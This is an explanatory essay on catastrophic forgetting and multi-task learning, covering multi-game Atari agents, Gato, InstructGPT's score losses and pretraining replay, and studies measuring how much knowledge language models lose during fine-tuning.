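In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) went back to learning from other agents. They trained a 200-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 4.1 billion steps of play recorded from DQNs that had each learned one of 41 games. The recordings covered every stage of the DQNs' training, so they included a lot of bad play.

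The model learned to predict the next item in a sequence of screens, future returns, actions and rewards. It predicted the return as a category, much as a language model predicts a word. This largely avoids the problem that PopArt addresses, because the loss depends on the probability the model gives the right answer, not on the number of points at stake. Hessel and colleagues had pointed out that such losses are naturally well scaled, and thought this might be why joint training had become common sooner outside reinforcement learning.

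A model that simply imitated these recordings would often play badly. So at each step Lee and colleagues had it first pick a return that was high but still plausible, and then an action to go with it. They picked the return by adding a bonus to its log-probability:

log P(R) + κ (R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low)

With κ = 10 and returns between −20 and 100, each additional 12 points multiplies a return's chance of selection by about 2.7. A high return can still be less likely to be selected than a more modest one if its log-probability is low enough.

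Leaving out the best and worst quarters of the games, the model averaged 126% of human level. The recorded play averaged 101% on the same measure, so the model outperformed the agents it had learned from. Networks trained on one game each still did better. Lee and colleagues also trained a variant of DQN on the games together, using its own play, and it reached a median of 68%. They suggested that learning from recordings is easier because the model does not also have to explore the games. They trained each model only once, so another run could give somewhat different figures.

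### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a DeepMind transformer with 1.2 billion weights trained on 604 tasks. The tasks included playing Atari games, navigating 3D worlds and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato was also trained on text and captioned images. Hadsell was again a co-author.

To train Gato as a single network, Reed and colleagues converted all its data into sequences of tokens, the numbered units a language model processes. Words became numbers from 0 to 31,999, and each robot joint movement became one of 1,024 further values. Gato learned to predict the next token when that token was text or an action. Each batch of training data mixed domains. Gato had no task labels, but in testing the researchers usually gave it part of a successful demonstration first.

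Gato scored more than half as well as a specialist on over 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, and on a real robot it stacked unfamiliar shapes about as well as a system trained only for stacking. Its captions were rudimentary, and its answers in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

Training on many kinds of tasks seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human on 44 of 51 games. They took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. That is plausible, but Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training mixture, so the comparison cannot show whether Gato was limited by its size or by having less training on Atari.

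| Agent | Atari games in one network | Learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint DQN (Rusu and colleagues, 2015) | 3 | Its own play | 83.5% of separate DQNs |
| Policy distillation (2015) | 10 | Single-game DQNs | 89.3% of its teachers |
| Actor-Mimic (2015) | 8 | Single-game DQNs | 28% to 288% of its teachers |
| IMPALA with PopArt (2018) | 57 | Its own play | Median 110.7% of human level |
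| Multi-Game Decision Transformer (2022) | 41 | Recordings of single-game DQNs | 126% of human level (middle half of games) |
| Gato (2022) | 51, plus other tasks | Recordings of specialist agents | Human level or better on 23 games |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the 2015 papers measured against DQNs and the later ones against people.

### All at once, or one after another

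Reed and colleagues distinguished between using one architecture for many tasks, as DQN did, and using one set of weights, as Gato did. Measured by what one set of weights could play, the progress since 2015 was large. But every network in the table trained on all its games at the same time. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues had an agent learn ten games in sequence without EWC, it never learned to play more than one.

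Several of the groups later trained their networks sequentially, by teaching them something new. Parisotto and colleagues used the weights of their 13-game student to initialize a DQN for another game. On Breakout, after 2 million frames, this DQN scored about 102 points, compared with 5 for one that started from random weights. On Robotank, starting from the student's weights lowered the score after 10 million frames, to 23 compared with 34 from random weights. The researchers replaced the student's output layer and tested how fast the network learned the new game, not whether it could still play the 13 old ones.

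Lee and colleagues likewise held back five games and fine-tuned their model on a small sample of play from each. Training on the first 41 games helped, but they fine-tuned a separate copy for every new game, so each of those five games again had its own network. With Gato, the benefit of earlier training depended on the task. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blocks in a new colour order, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. On the Atari game Boxing, which Reed and colleagues had held back from training, earlier training gave no benefit.

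Later work has mostly extended the same approach. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) builds on Lee and colleagues' model, which learns many games from recorded gameplay. *OmniActor* (2025) describes GEA, a 2025 agent that plays games, controls robots and operates graphical interfaces. GEA combines supervised fine-tuning with online reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts.

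Direct joint training still doesn't always work well. *SEAgent* (2025) presents an agent that learns to use computer programs through practice. Training one agent on all the programs at once gave worse results than training a specialist for each. The researchers therefore trained the specialists first and distilled them into one network, as Rusu and Parisotto had done with Atari ten years earlier. They then trained that network further on several programs, and the final agent did better than the specialists combined.

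## How do large pretrained models hold many skills at once?

Large language models learn most of their skills together, as Gato and the multi-game Atari agents did. Developers gather text on as many subjects as they can, shuffle it, and train one network to predict it. Examples of every common skill recur throughout training, so the network never has to retain one of these skills for long without practice. Pretraining therefore avoids catastrophic forgetting without solving it, and the problem returns when developers train the finished network on something else.

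### Shuffled text as joint training

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a well-documented example. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe a network with 175 billion weights that trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Its loss was the average over that text of

−log p(next token | the text before it)

This single objective covers many tasks because the text contains examples of them. Predicting what follows "The French for cheese is" takes some French, and predicting what follows "17 + 25 =" takes some arithmetic. Nobody has to label the task, since the preceding text usually shows what it is. The objective also avoids the differences in reward scale that PopArt corrected between Atari games.

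About 60% of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 22% from a more selective set of web pages, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia (the figures are rounded). Brown and colleagues sampled the better sources more often than their size warranted, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text.

Training made about 94,000 updates to the weights, each using 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens. At 3% of the mixture, Wikipedia would supply about 47 passages per update. Even a skill that appears in one passage in 100,000 would come up about every 64 updates, or nearly 1,500 times in all. In McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, by contrast, the network never practiced the "ones" facts again after training on the "twos" began.

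The order of training examples can matter even when the examples stay the same. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) describes an experiment in which Kocmi and Bojar trained networks to translate English into Czech, using the same examples once each. When they sorted the examples from long to short, the network learned to produce long sentences and then lost the ability. Sorting from short to long did not cause this loss and gave slightly better results than shuffling. The loss seems to depend on which kinds of examples are missing from the last part of training.

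Shuffling the training data prevents forgetting only of what keeps recurring in it. *Hubble* (2025), which trained a set of language models for studying memorisation, inserted certain Wikipedia passages 256 times during a limited part of pretraining. The models' memory of the passages improved while copies were being inserted, peaked when the insertions stopped, and then decayed. Some forgetting therefore goes on throughout pretraining, but it affects particular passages more than broad skills such as grammar, which almost any text exercises.

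### What became of the storage objection

Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew that interleaving prevents forgetting, but they thought it impractical to store old data for large numbers of tasks.

Text needs very little storage per task. GPT-3's portion of Common Crawl took up 570 gigabytes after filtering, while CLEAR's standard store for three maze tasks could have needed about 17 times as much uncompressed. OpenAI also didn't have to collect examples for each task, because people had already written them and put them online. One page can also serve several tasks. For example, a chemistry article in French gives practice in both chemistry and French.

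The main expense was computing power, because every update meant running a 175-billion-weight network over millions of tokens. Companies willing to pay for it could train on a vast mixture of data from the start, so they didn't need a method like EWC at this stage. Pretraining requires the data in advance, so it still doesn't help an agent that meets its tasks one after another.

### Training in stages

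A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further, usually with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers of its own. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) explains that without the supervised stage, reinforcement learning may lack a reliable signal or produce unreadable reasoning. In the paper's experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered general scores in all four of the small models tested.

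Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show how these stages relate to joint and sequential training. They write the whole process as minimising

Σ_s λ_{s,t} L_s(θ)

where L_s is the loss on data source s and λ_{s,t} is that source's share of the training data at time t. The sources can be web text, example answers, or the model's own successful answers, since suitable forms of reinforcement learning fit the same formula. If several shares stay above zero throughout, this is joint training. In the usual pipeline, the share of pretraining text drops from 1 to 0 when the next stage begins, which makes it sequential training.

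The sequence of training stages can be long. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, DeepSeek-R1 went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on its own best outputs, and then more reinforcement learning. *ACLArena* (2026), a test bed for such pipelines, calls the training of an industrial agent "fundamentally a continual learning problem".

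### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

OpenAI ran into this problem when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked answers from the models, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model produced 256,000 answers, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted its weights so that its answers would score higher on the reward model.

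Contractors preferred answers from the finished InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. But with PPO alone, the model got worse at several public language tests. The scores below are for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
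| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

After training with PPO alone, the model's translation score fell by a third and its SQuADv2 score by a quarter. These losses are serious, but far from the total forgetting in the 1989 addition experiment. Some of the drop may come from a change in style, because the translation test and both passage tests measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer. Other abilities improved. On a test of common misconceptions, the share of true answers rose from 28% to 76%.

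The last column of the table shows the remedy, which was to mix pretraining text back in. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is its reward. π is the probability that the current model assigns, and π_SFT is the probability under the fine-tuned model that PPO started from. The β term penalises answers that are much more likely than they were under that starting model. The γ term is the ordinary pretraining objective, applied to pieces of pretraining text, z. With PPO alone, γ is zero.

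The γ term is a form of replay. For every answer the model produced, it also trained on eight pretraining examples, about two million in all. Even if each example filled GPT-3's 2,048-token window, they would total only 1.4% of the original training tokens. With four examples per answer, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. Preliminary tests with 32 looked better but took several times as long. Using eight examples doubled the training time, but the stage still needed less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

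The β term, like EWC, is meant to preserve the old model without its old data, but it constrains the model's answers instead of its weights. In tests on a smaller model, Ouyang and colleagues found that raising β alone, even to 100 times its usual value, did not fully recover the lost scores and substantially reduced the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the old and new models only on answers to the training prompts, so it can miss damage to a skill that those prompts rarely require. A broad sample of pretraining text will usually include some practice of that skill.

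Replay recovered only about three quarters of the loss on DROP and on translation. Translation is probably the fairer test, since the researchers had used DROP and SQuADv2 to decide how much weight to give pretraining text. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 with PPO alone and rose only to 15.2 with replay. Reinforcement learning may not have been the main cause of that loss, because GPT-3 with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8.

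### Mixing the later stages too

Some developers have since extended joint training to reinforcement learning. The chip company NVIDIA used to train its models on different tasks in separate stages, which often degraded some capabilities. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all the tasks simultaneously was more stable and gave better results overall. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports mixing reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at every step, because training on agent tasks alone risked catastrophic forgetting and training on one domain after another eroded skills in the earlier ones.

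These are companies' accounts of their own choices, and one experiment partly contradicts them. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained with reinforcement learning on five environments in turn mostly resisted forgetting. The exceptions included a household simulation and a search-based question-answering task, both of which benefited little from training on the other environments. Perhaps an agent keeps a skill as long as later tasks use it, in which case the need for mixing depends on how much the tasks have in common.

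Developers also have practical reasons to keep some training stages separate. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) described joint training on most tasks followed by a separate stage for software engineering, because attempts at software engineering tasks take much longer to generate and would have delayed the rest. Two months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) described a joint stage that included software engineering along with office work, mathematics, safety and chat.

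Song and colleagues went further and mixed the stages of training together. They trained a small network of 124 million weights to solve reasoning puzzles. In the staged version, it trained on general text, then on worked solutions, and then on its own attempts through reinforcement learning. In the mixed version, the solutions also appeared near the end of pretraining and throughout reinforcement learning. Mixing gave higher accuracy for the same amount of computation, and in their wider experiments it could also preserve broader capabilities. GPT-3 was about 1,400 times as large as this network, so the puzzle result may not carry over to the biggest models. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly found that models retained material from a later stage better if some of it had already appeared in pretraining.

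### Learning from the prompt

Pretrained models can also pick up a task without any change to their weights. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model on thousands of examples or more for each task. This produced good models, but often a separate one for each task, as with Lee and colleagues' held-out Atari games. Brown and colleagues instead put an instruction or some worked examples before the question and let GPT-3 continue the pattern. They call this in-context learning.

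In-context learning works because a model's answer depends on the text it is given as well as on its weights. It changes only the text, so it does not overwrite the skills stored in the weights.

One of the tests was LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples in the prompt and 86.4% with several examples, which showed it that the answer should be a single word. One example was not enough to make this clear, and the score dropped to 72.5%. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, examples raised GPT-3's score from 14.6% to 29.9%. A much smaller model fine-tuned for such questions scored 36.6%, so learning from the prompt still worked less well than training on some tasks.

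A skill learned from examples in the prompt lasts only while those examples remain in the context window. The next conversation starts from the same weights, so the user has to supply the examples again. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens typically held 10 to 100 examples. Newer models have much larger windows, and some keep notes in files, but neither the larger windows nor the notes change the weights.

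Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it learned in pretraining. It could use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing one definition, which suggests at least some flexibility. But where the model only recognises a task, in-context learning selects among skills that joint training has already put into the weights and adds no new ones.

### Breadth and the narrowness argument

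By late 2026 a single model could do work in many unrelated fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists software engineering, scientific research, financial analysis, hardware design and robotics among the model's uses. It also reports that the model scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines.

This breadth contradicts both the claim that each skill needs its own network and Etzioni's picture of AI as a collection of "narrow savants". But these models learned most of their skills together, so their breadth is consistent with the claim that a network loses one task when it trains on another. InstructGPT's falling scores suggest that even a very large network can lose some of its earlier skill this way.

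Another premise of the argument was that general intelligence needs a single system that accumulates skills. Models like Fable meet that requirement if it means holding many skills at once, but their breadth alone cannot show that they could keep adding skills indefinitely without losing old ones. The conclusion that general AI was far off can no longer rest on the idea that one network can do only one thing.

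## Do large pretrained models still forget when they are fine-tuned?

Large pretrained models still forget when developers fine-tune them. InstructGPT's falling scores were an early example, and researchers have since found losses in models of many kinds and sizes. In one comparison of released models, the loss ranged from about 2% of what a model had known to more than half.

### Counting lost answers

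Researchers usually measure forgetting by the change in a model's average test score, which can hide losses that are offset by gains. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning. It may have kept the same 70 correct answers, or lost ten and gained ten others. The average is the same in both cases, but the gains don't make up for the losses, because learning a fact about one US president doesn't restore a forgotten fact about another.

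Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. They define forgetting as the share of questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it. The share that went from wrong to right is backward transfer. The two are related to the average score by

change in average score = backward transfer − forgetting

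Most such tests are multiple choice, so some of these changes are only luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If its score is a, the wrong answers, 1 − a, make up (k − 1)/k of its guesses, so the lucky guesses come to (1 − a)/(k − 1). A model that scores 80% on a four-option test has guessed about 6.7% of the answers correctly and knows about 73.3%. The share of questions that should go from right to wrong by luck alone is then

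(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and they subtract this from the observed forgetting. If the score falls from 80% to 70% and 10% of the questions went from right to wrong, luck accounts for 2 points and the corrected figure is 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which does not match its own formula.)

The correction is probably too small. Its second factor is the model's overall error rate after training, 30% in the example, but lucky guesses occur on questions the model did not know. If the model still does not know them, it will get three quarters of them wrong, so luck would account for 5 points instead of 2. Harmon and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a stricter count that included only questions on which repeated runs of the same model agreed. The corrected figures are therefore a good guide to which kinds of training cause more forgetting, but they may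 be somewhat too high.

Models can also forget how to solve problems within a single training run. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models could no longer solve problems that earlier versions from the same run had solved.

### What released models lost

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, each a model before and after some stage of training, on about 100 sets of questions. Most of the models belonged to Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, or to Meta's Llama family. The table shows some of the results as percentages of all questions, except in the last column, which gives the loss as a share of the model's earlier knowledge.

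| Training | Weights | Lost | Gained | Known before | Share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (Qwen2.5) | 3 billion | 8.5 | 10.5 | 50.2 | 17% |
| Instruction tuning (Qwen2.5) | 32 billion | 6.7 | 8.2 | 72.3 | 9% |
| Further pretraining on code (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 32 billion | 6.4 | 5.1 | 74.6 | 9% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math) | 7 billion | 12.9 | 6.3 | 60.4 | 21% |
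| Reasoning, from a base model (QwQ) | 32 billion | 5.4 | 10.3 | 72.3 | 7% |
| Reasoning, small data set (s1.1) | 32 billion | 3.9 | 6.2 | 74.3 | 5% |
| Reasoning, large mixed data set (OpenThinker2) | 32 billion | 2.9 | 5.3 | 74.3 | 4% |
| Reasoning, large data set of code only (Nemotron) | 14 billion | 14.9 | 5.8 | 72.1 | 21% |
| Mathematics only (OpenMath2) | 8 billion | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 | 53% |

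In several rows the model gained more correct answers than it lost, so its average score rose even though it had forgotten something. The gains were concentrated in mathematics and logic. QwQ, for example, gained 54.8 points on mathematics problems without answer options and lost only 1.1.

The losses were also uneven. Instruction tuning made the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model forget 25.3 points out of the 79.1 that it had known in the category that Harmon and colleagues call culture. That category contains only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films, so the result can't show that the model lost a third of its knowledge of human culture.

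Forgetting depended most clearly on the breadth of the training data. Models trained on mathematics or code alone usually forgot more than those trained on a mixture, and their performance fell most in subjects far from their training, such as the liberal arts. This is expected, since training on a broad mixture is closer to joint training.

The amount of data had a less consistent effect. Small data sets caused little forgetting, but the results for large ones varied too much to show a trend. Harmon and colleagues also found no systematic difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but this is weak evidence because the models they compared also differed in their starting points and data.

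The size of the change in the weights also predicted forgetting poorly. Harmon and colleagues divided the length of the change in the weights by the length of the original weights. The result was 87% for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder and only 1.8% for the first OpenThinker model, which is the same size. But Qwen2.5-Coder lost 7.6% of the questions, while OpenThinker lost 12.6%. The curvature formula allows for this, though it is unreliable for a change as large as 87%. The training text may also help explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-Coder trained on a huge, loosely filtered collection from the web that probably included enough ordinary prose to act as a form of replay.

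### When a wrong answer is only in the wrong form

Some of the measured forgetting is a change in how a model formats its answers. Harmon and colleagues found that a coding model might follow its answer to a question about a US president with a block of code, or put the answer inside the code. Other coding models gave a number when the test asked for the letter of an option. A program that looks for the letter marks such answers as wrong.

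The models with further pretraining seemed to forget a great deal when Harmon and colleagues tested them without worked examples, but much of this forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few examples to show the format. The researchers therefore gave examples to every base model (one that had not yet learned to follow instructions). They also had a second language model pick out the answers, which made the most extreme results less extreme but did not change the trends.

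This solution complicates the comparisons that begin with a base model. The earlier version's prompt included worked examples and the later version's usually did not, so the result combines the effect of training with that of a different prompt. OpenMath2 seems to be affected too. The paper groups it with models trained from an instruction-tuned starting point, but its starting scores are identical to those of the base Llama model. The difference in prompts is unlikely to explain all of a loss as large as OpenMath2's 53%, but it may have affected the exact figure.

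Harmon and colleagues conclude that sequential training does not always make a model catastrophically forget what it learned in pretraining. They contrast their results with research on continual learning, which mostly reports severe losses. Part of the difference is surely due to selection, since developers test their models, adjust the training mixture when scores fall, and release the versions they are satisfied with. Results for released models therefore show how well careful developers can limit forgetting, but not how much a network forgets when nobody takes precautions.

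### Does pretraining protect a network?

Researchers proposed that pretraining protects against forgetting soon after they identified the problem. In 1993 McRae and Hetherington found that pretraining reduced interference in small networks, though their paper's title claimed that it eliminated interference. One likely reason for the reduction is that a pretrained network already has features that suit the new task, so its weights need to change less.

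Larger pretrained networks also seemed to forget less. Harmon and colleagues recount that Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer found this in 2022 for networks of up to about 100 million weights. Most of the experiments used images, but those with language showed a similar trend. If the trend continued, models a thousand times larger should hardly forget at all.

A year later, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported the opposite. They took four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that had already learned to follow instructions, and fine-tuned each on five tasks in turn:

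1. simplifying text
2. replying with empathy in a conversation
3. writing a question that a given passage answers
4. explaining how two sentences are related
5. writing headlines under constraints, such as including a certain word

The models trained on each task's data three times, without access to data from earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues then tested them on skills outside this training, using tests that included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and RACE, which uses reading comprehension questions from school exams. For each test, they calculated the percentage drop from the original score and averaged it over the five stages. On MMLU, the average drop was 9.5% for the smallest model and 18.4% for the largest, so they concluded that forgetting gets worse with model size in this range.

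However, the scores suggest a different reading. Questions on both tests have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The last column in each half of the table shows the share of knowledge lost by the end, after subtracting lucky guesses as described above.

| Weights | MMLU before | MMLU after | Knowledge lost | RACE before | RACE after | Knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
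| 1.1 billion | 27.2 | 23.8 | all | 36.8 | 27.3 | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 | 24.5 | all | 42.7 | 30.1 | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0 | 24.3 | all | 48.3 | 31.4 | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 92% | 48.8 | 33.1 | 66% |

On MMLU, every model ended up near chance (25%). The largest model started with the highest score and lost the most points, but it was the only one still above chance. On RACE, it lost proportionally less than the smallest model did. Luo and colleagues suggest that higher starting scores may explain why larger models lost more points. Larger models also lost more points on six reasoning tests, but the largest still scored 49.2% afterward, compared with 42.0% for the smallest.

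The experiment is therefore poor evidence that size makes forgetting worse, though it strongly suggests that forgetting can be severe. Fine-tuning on five narrow tasks removed nearly everything these models knew about the subjects in MMLU. They had not known much, since even the best began only 8 points above chance.

The same difficulty affects another of the study's conclusions, that broad instruction tuning protects a model during later fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues based this on a comparison of LLaMA with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of it. Reading comprehension fell by an average of 31.7% for LLaMA and 10.3% for Alpaca. But they also compared BLOOM with its instruction-tuned version, BLOOMZ, and there the tuned model had the larger drop, 26.8% against 12.0%. BLOOMZ had started more than 10 points higher and still finished slightly ahead. Alpaca also finished ahead of LLaMA.

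Several other factors could help explain why Luo's results differ from those of Ramasesh and his co-authors. The two groups used different kinds of tasks and models of very different sizes. Luo and colleagues also trained every size of BLOOMZ at the same learning rate, but a rate that suits a small model may be too high for a larger one. They tried only one order of the five tasks.

Later results mostly suggest that larger models forget less. In Harmon and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights lost about 17%, 14%, 11% and 9% of their known answers after instruction tuning. Further pretraining on code caused a loss of roughly 6 to 8 percentage points at each size, but this was a smaller share of what the larger models knew. The pattern has exceptions, and large models still forget. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 report from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company,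 in which instruction tuning made even a 67-billion-weight model worse at completing sentences.

### Can a model have too much pretraining?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining does not always protect a network better when it is fine-tuned. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining always scored better. After fine-tuning on a set of example conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

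Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The name is rather dramatic for a difference of 2% or 3%, but the direction is surprising, because training on 700 billion more tokens produced a slightly worse model. Poorly chosen learning rates are not an obvious explanation, since the researchers tuned the rate separately for each version. In a second test, they taught the models to answer questions about images. Longer pretraining kept improving that new skill, but the models lost more of their old ones.

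To find the cause, the researchers pretrained small models of their own, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. The same amount of noise worsened predictions more in models pretrained on more tokens.

This test measures curvature. The noise is as likely to push a weight up as down, so its first-order effects cancel on average, and the expected rise in the loss is approximately

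½ γ² Σ_i σ_i² H_ii

where γ is the strength of the noise, σ_i² is the variance of weight i's values at the start of pretraining, and H_ii is the curvature of the loss in that weight's direction. Greater damage from the same noise means that the model sits in a narrower minimum. Fine-tuning moves the weights in chosen directions instead of random ones, but Springer and colleagues found the same trend when they fine-tuned the small models at a fixed learning rate.

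Longer pretraining thus lowers the loss before fine-tuning but increases the damage that fine-tuning does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss after T trillion tokens of pretraining is 2 + 1/T, and that fine-tuning adds cT. With c = 0.25, the total is 3.25 after 1 trillion tokens, 3.0 after 2 trillion and 3.25 again after 4 trillion. The total is lowest at T = 1/√c, which here is 2 trillion tokens. If fine-tuning moves the weights twice as far, the damage is four times as great, so c becomes 1 and the best stopping point falls to 1 trillion. Springer and colleagues observed this kind of U-shaped curve, and the turning point came earlier when the weights changed more.

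The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may avoid it entirely, or they may reach the turning point later. OLMo-1B reached it at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per weight. If the turning point depends on that ratio, a 7-billion-weight model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. That is not far from current practice, since Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion, but nobody has shown that the turning point scales this way.

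### The role of the learning rate

Longer pretraining makes models more sensitive, and Rofin and colleagues traced much of this effect to the learning rate. They fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each at several learning rates. Among runs that had learned the new material equally well, as measured by training loss, those with higher rates had lost more general ability.

Their explanation starts with a single training step. As the step gets larger, the model's internal features drift in proportion, but the improvement on the new task grows more slowly. For example, if the loss is ½w² and the weight w is 1, moving the weight by 0.1 toward zero lowers the loss by 0.095, while moving it by 1 lowers the loss by 0.5. The step is ten times as large, but the improvement is only about five times as large. Over many steps, a model trained at a high learning rate accumulates more drift for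 the same progress.

The learning rate in pretraining has the opposite effect. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η, for the same reason that a very large EWC penalty made training diverge. At a rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, and at 0.01 it is 200. A high rate therefore keeps the network out of the sharpest minima. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model but lets it settle into a sharper minimum, where later changes do more harm. These exact limits may not apply to language models, which are trained with more complicated methods than plain gradient descent.

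Two models allowed a fairly direct test because their developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In both, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it dropped. Rofin and colleagues also measured forgetting after fine-tuning in one of them, the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3, and found that it jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, both sensitivity and forgetting should have risen steadily throughout.

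This casts some doubt on the original OLMo-1B result, since the later versions of that model had also trained at lower learning rates. Springer and colleagues knew about this problem, and in their own small models they lowered the rate to zero every time, whatever the length of pretraining. Longer pretraining still made the models more fragile. But a longer schedule also includes more steps at low rates, so their experiment cannot fully separate the effect of longer pretraining from that of lower rates. Rofin and colleagues attribute the fragility to the falling rate rather than to the token budget alone, and they call their evidence correlational.

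Their work also has practical limits. Most of the models had 1 to 3 billion weights. The researchers also compared models by their fit to the fine-tuning data rather than their performance on fresh examples of the new task, so they could not say which rate best balances learning and forgetting.

### How much is lost, and when

Fine-tuning can cause losses that test scores don't measure. In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues tested the knowledge, default behaviour and robustness of models with up to 80 billion weights, and found pronounced changes in the last two. Fine-tuning on instructions caused the largest changes relative to the original model. Training on people's preferences between answers caused smaller changes and sometimes restored part of what an earlier stage had lost. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken safety behaviour that a model learned in earlier training.

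Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when it leaves the original weights unchanged. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes those weights and trains a small set of additional ones. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to adapt two models with 7 and 8 billion weights to narrow tasks such as classifying contract clauses. Its method for restoring lost abilities raised the general scores of all six adapted models in the main test, but their average was still only 93.4% of what the base models had scored. Fine-tuning must therefore have lowered the average by more than 6.6%.

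A large model that is fine-tuned briefly or on a broad mixture of data usually loses 4% to 20% of its previously correct answers, though its average score may still rise. Heavy training on mathematics or code alone can raise that loss to between a fifth and a half. Small models trained on one narrow task after another, with no old data mixed in, can fall to chance on subjects that are no longer in their training data.

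## Is a forgotten skill erased or only hard to reach?

A model that scores at chance on an old test may have lost the skill, or it may still contain the skill without using it. The score is the same in both cases, but the repair is different. A better prompt or a few examples may bring back an unused skill, while developers would have to teach an erased one again. The difference also matters for safety, since training that stops a model from showing a dangerous ability may leave that ability in its weights.

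### Changing the prompt

The cleanest way to test whether a skill has been erased is to change the prompt and leave the weights alone. If a reworded question brings the skill back without giving away the answer, the skill must still have been in the weights. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan restored skills in fine-tuned models by rewording prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data.

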